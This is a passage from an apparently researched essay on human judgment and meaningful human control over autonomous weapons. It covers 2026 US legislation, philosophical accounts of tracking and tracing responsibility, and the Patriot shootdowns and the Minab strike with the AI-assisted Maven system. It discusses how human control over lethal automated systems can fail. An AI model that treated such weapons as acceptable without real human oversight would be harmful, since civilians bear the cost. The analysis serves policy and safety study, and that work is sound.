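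There is a reasonable case for requiring "judgment" rather than "control". "Control" suggests that a person is operating the weapon, but a crew that fires a homing missile at a ship exercises judgment before launch and has no control afterwards. "Appropriate" also allows the level of judgment to vary. When a gun has seconds to stop an incoming missile, there is no time for the deliberation that a planned strike on a headquarters deserves.

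Critics answer that a standard this flexible excludes very little. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic examined the directive with Human Rights Watch and warned that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them.

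The rule on time and area supports the critics, because it requires a weapon to operate within the commander's intentions but does not limit those intentions. A weapon that searches a whole province for a week complies if the commander intended it to. Much therefore depends on the officials who carry out the senior review, since for the weapons they review, "appropriate" means in practice whatever they accept. Their standard may be demanding, but outsiders cannot tell because the results are secret.

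"Judgment" and "control" are closer in meaning than one would expect from the argument over them. Horowitz and Scharre's three components of meaningful human control match the directive closely, and Scharre worked on both. Article 36's stricter version, which requires an operator to start each attack, does not match it. The real disagreement is about how many strikes one human decision may cover, and using the word "control" would not settle that either.

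Human judgment is harder to model check than human control. An engineer can specify that a stop command must always work, but no variable in the weapon's software records whether a commander properly considered the proportionality of an attack.

### The Senate's attempt at a definition

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more specific in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The text came mainly from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. It also included much of the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly had introduced on 4 June. According to Liang, the committee still largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomy and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

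The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would write the senior review into law and list what a weapon must have. The table shows to what extent engineers could express each item as a property for a model checker.

| Requirement in the Senate draft | Checkable? | Possible property | What a proof would leave open |
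|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | Partly | The weapon attacks only while an operator's station is connected | Whether the operator is paying attention |
| Means to intervene or terminate | Yes | After a stop command arrives, no new attack begins | Whether the operator sends it in time |
| Fail-safe that enables manual control | Yes | After a detected fault, the weapon acts only on manual commands | Faults that the system does not detect |
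| Adequate monitoring data | Partly | The weapon reports every change of operating state | Whether a person can understand the reports |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Partly | No attack begins before the data and the rule applied are in the log | What to record if learned software has no readable rule |
| Compliance with law and rules of engagement | Partly | No attack inside a listed no-strike area | Judgements such as proportionality |
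| Working as anticipated against adaptive enemies | Partly | The other properties hold for every enemy action in the model | Tactics that nobody put in the model |
| No use of AI or autonomy to decide on a nuclear launch | Partly | No launch order without an earlier human authorisation | Whether the person really made the decision |
| Repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | No | None, since it is a duty of the department | |

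Checking several items together can expose conflicts between them. For example, if a fault occurs while the radio link is down, the weapon waits for manual commands that cannot arrive. If the designer had also required the weapon to return to base eventually, a model checker would find this conflict at once, and the designer would have to choose what the weapon does by default in that case. The repository isn't a property of any weapon, but it could help with proofs because a near miss may reveal something the model left out.

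The House committee's version was less detailed. Basumallik and colleagues report that it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. This addresses accountability more directly than most of the Senate's list. The Senate draft does not mention the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still use it.

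On 14 July the Senate failed, by 50 votes to 46, to move towards debating its committee's bill (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Eight days later the House passed its own version by 216 to 212 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). In October the Center for American Progress was still calling for robust guardrails in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

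The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) followed as a new text on 8 December. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually indicates a compromise between the two chambers. Its title on research and testing has a section on "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels", but no section heading there or in the title on procurement mentions human judgment in the use of force. Negotiators may have kept the framework elsewhere in the bill, since the previous year's rule on waivers was in a later part of that year's act. The bill was not yet law on 8 December, so the Senate's list had no legal force.

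### Pressure to move faster

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ninety days to update the directive and required him to review it every year afterwards. The deadline passed on 3 September. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the standard that outsiders can read.

Hegseth had set the direction in a January strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote. He wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He also required companies selling AI models to the department to accept "any lawful use" of them. Liang recounts that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to give up safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons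 and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute became a legal battle. According to Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, the June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, and many observers regard this rule as a response to that battle.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial capability by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing authorities if it does not.

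The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds. Under the directive, this office approves test plans for major weapons and evaluates whether the weapons have met the standards in realistic conditions. The Senate draft would also have made it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adaptive enemies. Better software proofs could replace some code checking, but not the office's trials against people trying to deceive the sensors.

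## The philosophers' standard: tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

Under the American standard, senior officials decide what level of human judgment is appropriate for each weapon. Philosophers have looked for a more general answer by asking what the control is for. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) makes an influential proposal that ties control to moral responsibility. On this account, people have meaningful control over a weapon if someone can fairly answer for what it does. If no one can, there is a responsibility gap, and *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) treats avoiding such gaps as the purpose of requiring meaningful human control.

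### Responsibility as a response to reasons

The proposal builds on an old dispute about free will. Human actions have causes, such as genes, upbringing and events in the brain, and philosophers disagree about whether people can still be responsible for what they do. Compatibilists hold that they can. They don't base responsibility on a special power to escape causes, so they can accept that a person may remain responsible after delegating a decision to a machine. To judge whether the person is responsible, they can ask what kind of process connected that person to the outcome.

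In 1998, John Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed an account of control that they called guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action if the mental process behind it meets two conditions. First, the process must respond to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would have led to a different action. Second, the process must be the person's own, which requires them to understand that their choices affect the world and that others may blame them for the effects. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help, but cannot leave the house, fails the first condition. A victim of brainwashing fails the second, because their behaviour responds to somebody else's reasons.

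Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from minds to equipment. If a commander acts through a weapon, the weapon, its software and its operators are all part of the process that produces the action. The two conditions should therefore hold for the whole process, where they become tracking and tracing.

### Tracking

Tracking requires the system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a crew uses a sensor to find out whether children are near a target. The sensor tracks their presence when it would report children if they were there and would not if they weren't. One correct report doesn't show this, because the sensor may have been right by luck.

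Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the difference with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Their weapon example is Goalkeeper, an automatic gun that protects ships from missiles. They write that a British Goalkeeper classified an Argentine Exocet as friendly during the Falklands War because allies used the same type of missile. The history is doubtful, since the Royal Navy adopted Goalkeeper only after that war. In the fault they describe, the commander's reason to fire was that a missile came from the enemy, but the gun classified missiles by type.

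The same gun can meet the condition in a simpler setting. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues report in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) that crews use its autonomous mode against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are clearly identifiable and falling debris does less harm. Almost nothing else there flies at a ship at that speed, so a crude test of speed and direction is enough for the gun to follow the commander's reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also recommend simplifying the setting for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists, for example by giving the cars their own lanes.

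The definition requires the system to track human reasons but doesn't specify whose. They may be those of the operator, the commander, the designers or the legislators. An assessor therefore has to decide whose reasons are relevant before testing anything, and people who agree on the definition may still disagree about this.

### Tracing and the responsibility gap

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Similarly, a driver who is too drunk to control the car is still responsible for a crash, because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

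A commander may launch an autonomous weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the law of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that this attack satisfies both the tracking and tracing conditions, because the weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons and the commander is clearly culpable. An attack can therefore be a war crime and still be under meaningful human control, which is why they call such control necessary but not sufficient for morally acceptable use.

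Tracing can fail even when no one has bad intentions. In another of their examples, the programmers know the weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, because they expect commanders to make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because they have too little training or experience with it. There is a responsibility gap because no single person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

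Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, describe how this gap could appear in court. A conviction for a war crime requires proof of intent or knowledge. A commander could say that no one would have foreseen such a bizarre error of perception, while programmers and manufacturers could say that their roles were limited and that testing for every battlefield is impossible. The state could pay compensation regardless of fault, but Amoroso and Tamburrini reject this as a substitute for criminal trials, which punish individuals and declare that what they did was wrong.

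The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a stricter definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in those situations without the order. The difficulty is in judging which situations are relevantly similar. The commander needs good grounds for believing that the actual battlefield resembles the one they had in mind, and those grounds are weak in a crowded city with enemies who adapt. Similarly, an engineer who has proved something about a model needs good grounds for believing that the model resembles the real situation before relying on the proof.

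### Control without steering, and steering without control

Neither condition requires anyone to steer the weapon or approve each shot. The military lawyer Mark Roorda has argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control even if no operator takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control from a distance in space and time, but they don't think existing procedures are sufficient. A commander may have a duty to consider the weapon's accuracy, its vulnerability to hacking and the chance of switching it off in time, but be unable to judge them. Commanders who rely heavily on computers may also feel less responsible for the results.

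A person who approves every attack can have less control than this distant commander. Suppose an operator has four seconds to approve each target and sees only the label "enemy tank", which comes from a classifier that responds to the background of the picture. The operator would have approved an ambulance with the same label, so the attack does not track the reason for firing at tanks. The operator also does not understand the system well enough to be held responsible for the attack. Responsibility may trace back to whoever designed the station or put it into service, if that person knew about the fault. Otherwise there is a responsibility gap, even though a human approved every attack.

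This also creates duties before an operation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare the operator to an airline pilot, who should check in advance whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible without undue difficulty.

### Turning the conditions into an inspection

"Relevant reasons" and "proper moral understanding" are hard to inspect directly. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, took a legal approach and looked for common elements in the statements that states, organisations and scholars had published between 2013 and 2021. He arranged them in the order in which they matter to the "Deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon:

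1. Awareness: the Deployer understands the weapon, the surroundings and how the two will interact, including possible enemy countermeasures.
2. Weaponeering: the Deployer decides whether to use this weapon at all.
3. Context control: the Deployer limits the targets, the area and the time, and may keep a live link to the weapon.
4. Predictability: awareness and context control together let the Deployer foresee what the weapon will do.
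5. Accountability: the earlier steps make it fair to blame the Deployer for a violation.

An assessor could ask for training records, test results, the date of the last reconnaissance and the limits entered before launch. The order matters because a weakness at one step can require stronger measures at another. For example, a commander who doesn't fully understand a weapon can compensate by limiting its use much more tightly. Kwik found open disagreement only about the live link, which some sources regard as essential and others say the law doesn't require. He includes it but leaves the question unsettled.

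Kwik believes his scheme resolves the responsibility gap. Awareness and predictability supply the knowledge that a court looks for, and the choice of weapon and limits supplies the causal link. This works for a well-informed commander, but the overconfident commander in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example lacked the awareness that the scheme starts from. That commander may have been negligent or reckless, but Amoroso and Tamburrini say a war crime requires intent or knowledge. The scheme makes gaps less likely by specifying what commanders should learn, but it doesn't close every gap that arises when they fail to learn it.

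Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, objects that Kwik concentrates on the operator. Kwik's central figure is the Deployer, but he does leave out most of the people who shape a weapon before it reaches the battlefield. Calvert's framework is meant for any autonomous system and arranges people by their proximity to it. A car's driver is close to it, while designers, regulators and society are further away but still influence what it does. An assessor would inspect a map of these people and how each can affect the system.

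Calvert and colleagues have also proposed a score for tracing in automated driving, based on how far each person involved can exercise meaningful control. Such a score could show where control is weak. But tracing requires one person with both kinds of understanding, so an assessor could not add up partial understanding from several people. The programmers and commanders in the earlier example might have a high combined score even though none of them meets that requirement alone.

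### Different control for different missions

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people must keep three roles however a weapon is controlled. A person must be able to prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, must be answerable under criminal law, and must make the decisions about life and death, because a weapon is not a moral agent. The control needed to preserve these roles depends on the mission, where it happens and how the weapon works, so they reject a single level of control for all weapons. Instead, they propose if-then rules that assign each case one of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

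| Level | Division of tasks | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects and engages the target | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve them | If states agree, for example for targets chosen during planning, or in deserts or on the high seas where no civilians are present |
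| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | If states agree, and only for defence against equipment such as missiles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Not allowed, unless limits on space and time are so tight that the decisions reliably trace to a person |

A weapon that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is less predictable, which counts in favour of the higher levels of human control. The Harpy would therefore not qualify for an exception when it searches for hours on its own. The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. In one mode it searches a "kill box" that an operator has marked out, and Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that the missile then selects the target, rather than the person. An early version had only this mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force ordered a modification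 that lets a person select the target with a laser.

An assessor would compare the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities with the agreed exceptions, and check that the required controls exist. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the weapon must give operators information they can understand and reasons for its proposals, and that training must cover its likely failures. States would have to agree on each exception, which is politically difficult. The default also depends heavily on the quality of level 2 control, because a person who always chose the program's first suggestion would formally comply.

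### Reserving moral decisions for people

Van Diggelen and colleagues, at the Dutch research institute TNO, turn the requirement into a division of labour. People make all moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as life, safety or privacy. Machines may carry out a moral decision only after a person has made it. People also need enough time and information to make these decisions.

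The designers can choose between advance and real-time control. Advance control gives people time to think but relies on older information, while real-time control uses current information but may leave too little time to think. In one of their patterns, a surveillance drone flies by itself until a person notices civilians and takes over. In another, a person tells the drone before the mission not to fly low over civilians, and the drone obeys.

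Even with an advance order, the drone must still recognise civilians, and a mistake there changes whose privacy it invades. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between carrying out a moral decision and making one is unclear. A guided torpedo carries out its crew's decision. A vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has more freedom to interpret its orders, and van Diggelen and colleagues leave experts to judge whether that freedom amounts to making a moral decision.

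Their assessor would observe people at work. They propose to measure whether team members feel in control, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they afterwards find the team's decisions ethically appropriate. In an early trial, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion, accompanied by unarmed robot dogs. Soldiers said that not knowing what a robot was doing out of sight reduced their sense of control. Some also warned that control should not mean approving many of the robots' activities, because of the workload. The trial is too small to validate the method, but it does show that users do not necessarily want more requests for approval. In the later paper *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024) stress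 that control is a matter of degree and varies with the setting and the competence of people and machines.

### Does the demand rule out permissible weapons?

Wood (2026, *Ethics and Information Technology*) accepts that weapons should be under meaningful human control but argues that some versions of the demand are "bans in disguise". If a person must directly control each attack, no weapon may operate without supervision. That would prohibit anti-missile and vehicle protection systems that few people object to, and perhaps older weapons that scatter several warheads over an area.

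This is a fair objection to a literal reading of Article 36's original requirement that a person start each attack. It is weaker against the other proposals. Human Rights Watch openly wants a ban, as Wood concedes. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow anti-missile systems at level 4, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly do not require a human decision shortly before each attack.

Wood has a separate argument against tracking. A thermostat that keeps an office at the temperature its owner likes is under the owner's control. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and the room is too cold, the thermostat fails to respond to a moral reason for turning up the heat. Wood says the owner has been forgetful but has not lost control. Likewise, someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where the bullets land, and is using it with gross negligence.

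Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a partial answer. Their condition applies to people and equipment together, so the thermostat doesn't need information about the colleague, provided that the owner can respond in time. But Wood is right that a commander can keep control of a device while neglecting important reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own example of the deliberate war crime depends on this. The case of the gun is less convincing. Campaigners demanded control over attacks, and people in the line of fire care more about where the bullets land than about who is holding the gun. Wood himself writes that users have control if they can reasonably foresee the outcomes and know how to limit them, which someone who shoots blindly can hardly do.

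Wood's own proposal is closer to tracking than his criticism suggests. He would let a commander use an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, but only at night and away from farms and building sites. He would regard the weapon as an extension of the commander's will even if it hit a bulldozer by mistake. This is control through orders given in advance, similar to giving self-driving cars separate lanes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also require the limits to make the weapon respond to the right facts reliably enough, and the commander to understand the remaining risk.

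Wood worries more about software that recommends targets, because people may defer to it and "offload" their will even when they make every final decision. His view conflicts with that of Amoroso and Tamburrini, who allow such software by default at level 2 and exclude most unsupervised weapons at level 5. Philosophy alone cannot settle whether a person who chooses from a machine's list has more control than one who sets strict limits on a weapon and then leaves it unsupervised, because the answer depends on how people respond to such lists.

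### Which condition an engineer can write down

Tracking can be stated at least partly as a property of a machine, because it concerns what a system would do in different circumstances. An engineer could require that whenever civilians are present, no attack begins. A weapon that never fires would also satisfy this, so a second property has to require that whenever the commander has ordered an attack and nothing forbids it, an attack eventually begins. Exhaustive search suits a condition about "a great variety of possible worlds", as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put it.

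Such a proof takes the model's variables as given, so it could show that a weapon fires only at objects labelled "tank" even if the label depends on the weather in the picture. Engineers need other evidence that the label depends on whether the object is a tank, and people still have to decide which reasons the properties should express.

Tracing depends on what a person understands, so engineers can only specify signs of it. They could require that the weapon never starts searching until an identified commander with a valid training certificate has activated it. A proof would then guarantee that the log names a commander for every mission, but the overconfident commander could also meet this requirement. The assumptions behind a proof may be more useful to that commander than the proof itself. If the programmers write down that the results hold only where there are no bulldozers, and the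 commander reads this before choosing the area, the person who will answer for the attack learns something that only the programmers knew. An examiner would still have to question the commander to find out whether they understood it.

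## Human approval in practice: the Patriot shootdowns and the Minab strike

People who approve a machine's proposals have more or less control depending on what they know, how long they have to decide and how much they have learned to trust the machine. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew, and the official inquiries recorded many of these details. In 2026 an American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, in a campaign that used software to help choose targets, but much less is public about the decision to strike.

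Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with it as an Army engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. Hawley's early studies supported this because the software handled ambiguous situations poorly. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it.

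### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, while a Patriot crew nearby watched for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent the coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew, who had about one minute to decide, fired.

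The ministry's summary doesn't state which mode the battery was in. It calls the battery "autonomous", meaning cut off from its headquarters, and attributes the launch to the crew, so a person seems to have approved this shot. The crew followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

The crew's approval added little protection because almost everything they knew came from the system that had misidentified the aircraft. Its computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile, and the descending Tornado met its criteria, which were broad enough to cover many missile types from around the world. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The crew could not try the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still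 on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

Waiting might have saved the Tornado. The British board of inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew that waits when the target is a real anti-radiation missile may die.

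Model checking the firing rules would not have exposed this fault. The rules permitted the crew to fire at a track that met the criteria and did not answer, and the crew did so. The fault was in the criteria, which the board concluded should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave commanders what Hawley calls a "second look" before any launch.

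The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. On 2 April, a battery near Karbala reported an incoming missile to its command centre, and the command centre also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detected the track too and concluded that it was the missile's target. The matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". Two interceptors then destroyed an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

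By Hawley's account, the missile on the displays was a false track caused by radar interference. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and locked on to White's aircraft instead. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the agreement between the batteries was weak evidence of a real missile, because the same interference could have misled both.

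Accounts of the order to fire differ. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the centre's tactical director said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The wording of the official summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, fits Hawley's version better: the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and two missiles were launched.

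If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. The second look had failed because one order served both to prepare a launch and to permit it. Model checking is well suited to finding this kind of fault. An engineer could model the firing mode, the launcher's status and the presence of a hostile track, and require that no missile leaves before an operator orders that shot. The checker would then print a counterexample:

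automatic mode, launchers on standby → hostile track appears → launchers ordered to ready → missile fired

The checker would find the fault from the control logic alone, without data on whether the track is real, provided someone had thought to include the standby procedure in the model.

The case also tests the philosophers' tracing condition, which requires that someone who understood the system can answer for the outcome. The tactical director had the authority to give the order, but either didn't know what it would do or forgot under pressure. The director might still be answerable for forgetting, but if poor training was the cause, much of the responsibility would move to the people who designed that training. The Army's board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered this unwarranted, and Central Command told The Washington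 Post that no disciplinary action would follow.

### What the inquiries recommended

The published British recommendations mostly concerned aircraft and airspace. They included a transponder check after every take-off, a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure, and closer coordination between the people who planned and ran air operations.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But its operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks and not a campaign with 41,000 coalition sorties. With so many friendly flights, even very rare errors could lead to shootdowns. The board wanted the military to repair the encrypted identification system, which had already performed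 poorly in exercises, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also called for "more operator involvement and control", with changes to software, displays and training.

Crew training had been weak for years. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had shown that the system tended to misclassify tracks, but the Army neither fully corrected the problem nor taught operators about it. Crews practised routines rather than judgement. The Army's board of inquiry wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

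Giving operators more control might not have prevented the shootdowns. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. By 2017 Hawley considered reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation", because people are bad at staying alert for rare events. He observed that officials considered the requirement for human control met even if it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. The Army improved training by teaching operators to question the system's classifications, but he thought the courses were still too short.

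The immediate remedy in 2003 was blunter. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The units made no more launches in that campaign and, luckily, had no more ballistic missiles to stop. Getting approval often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile, so this form of human control could have led to deaths if Iraq had kept firing.

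More time does not guarantee a better decision either. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes had about four minutes between first seeing an Iranian airliner on radar and deciding to shoot it down. According to one reconstruction in *Machine Failing*, the ship's computer had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and when the crew asked about the old number, the computer returned data on an American aircraft landing on a carrier far away. This may be why several of the crew reported that the airliner was descending.

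### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile struck a primary school in Minab, according to an Associated Press reconstruction published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July. The Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame by then. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, or arguably inside its compound. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

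The campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed routes and munitions. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average does not measure how long anyone spent on a single target, because many people share the work and planners can prepare targets in advance. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely performed as programmed, but the people behind it may be unable to keep up.

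The evidence for outdated intelligence is strong. By March, The New York Times (2026) had reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), treated the reported use of old targeting data as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The data would have had to be very old, since a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in March, found that the school's separate entrances date to 2015 or early 2016 and that it had a play area by 2017. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

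AI's role in the strike is disputed. Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March blamed human error, as did the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review had named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old imagery and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) repeats this in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates the reporting, since the Pentagon had published no conclusion. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

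Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude models at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. In these statements, neither man said what that human saw or checked.

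Human error and over-reliance on software are compatible explanations. An old database entry can list a school as part of a naval base, a program can turn that entry into a proposed strike within minutes, and a person can approve it. Semafor notes that reviewers working from the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. They can hardly do so if their only evidence is the data behind the recommendation.

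A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that he submitted an initial version in April and that Central Command then held on to it. An official told CNN that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure in July to publish the findings, but the Pentagon had still not released them by late November. Nine months is not unusual for such an inquiry; the summary on the F/A-18 took twenty. Until the findings appear, outsiders cannot establish who approved the strike, what information they had or how long they took.

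### Why people defer to machines

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output. Hawley writes that it leads operators to stop monitoring closely and to accept recommendations without thinking. The general who commissioned his study of the Patriot crews complained of their "absolute trust in automation". CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that the design of an interface can contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

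Some trust is reasonable, however. A crew whose system has correctly identified every earlier missile has good reason to trust its next identification. That trust is less justified when the machine performs worse than its users. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe the 2026 system. The reported fault at Minab was also an outdated record, which better image recognition would not correct without a new image.

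### Measuring the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much a person contributes to what a system does. It uses entropy, written *H*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. For a weapon whose software labels objects and whose operator makes the final choice, let *Y* be the label and *Z* the outcome, engaged or not engaged. The person's share is

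Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The ratio is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome after seeing the label, divided by their uncertainty before seeing it. In the model, only the person can cause the remaining uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if the label determines the outcome and 1 if the label makes no difference.

Suppose the software examines 100 objects and labels 20 of them hostile. An operator who always agrees engages those 20 and no others. Before seeing a label, the observer knows only that the chance of an engagement is 20%, so *H*(*Z*) = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8, or about 0.72 bits. Once the observer knows the label, the outcome is certain, so *H*(*Z* | *Y*) = 0. The operator's share is 0 / 0.72 = 0, even though the operator approved every engagement. The table compares this operator with two others.

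| Operator | *H*(*Z* given *Y*) | *H*(*Z*) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the label | 0 | 0.72 | 0% |
| Refuses 5 of the 20 "hostile" objects and agrees otherwise | 0.16 | 0.61 | 27% |
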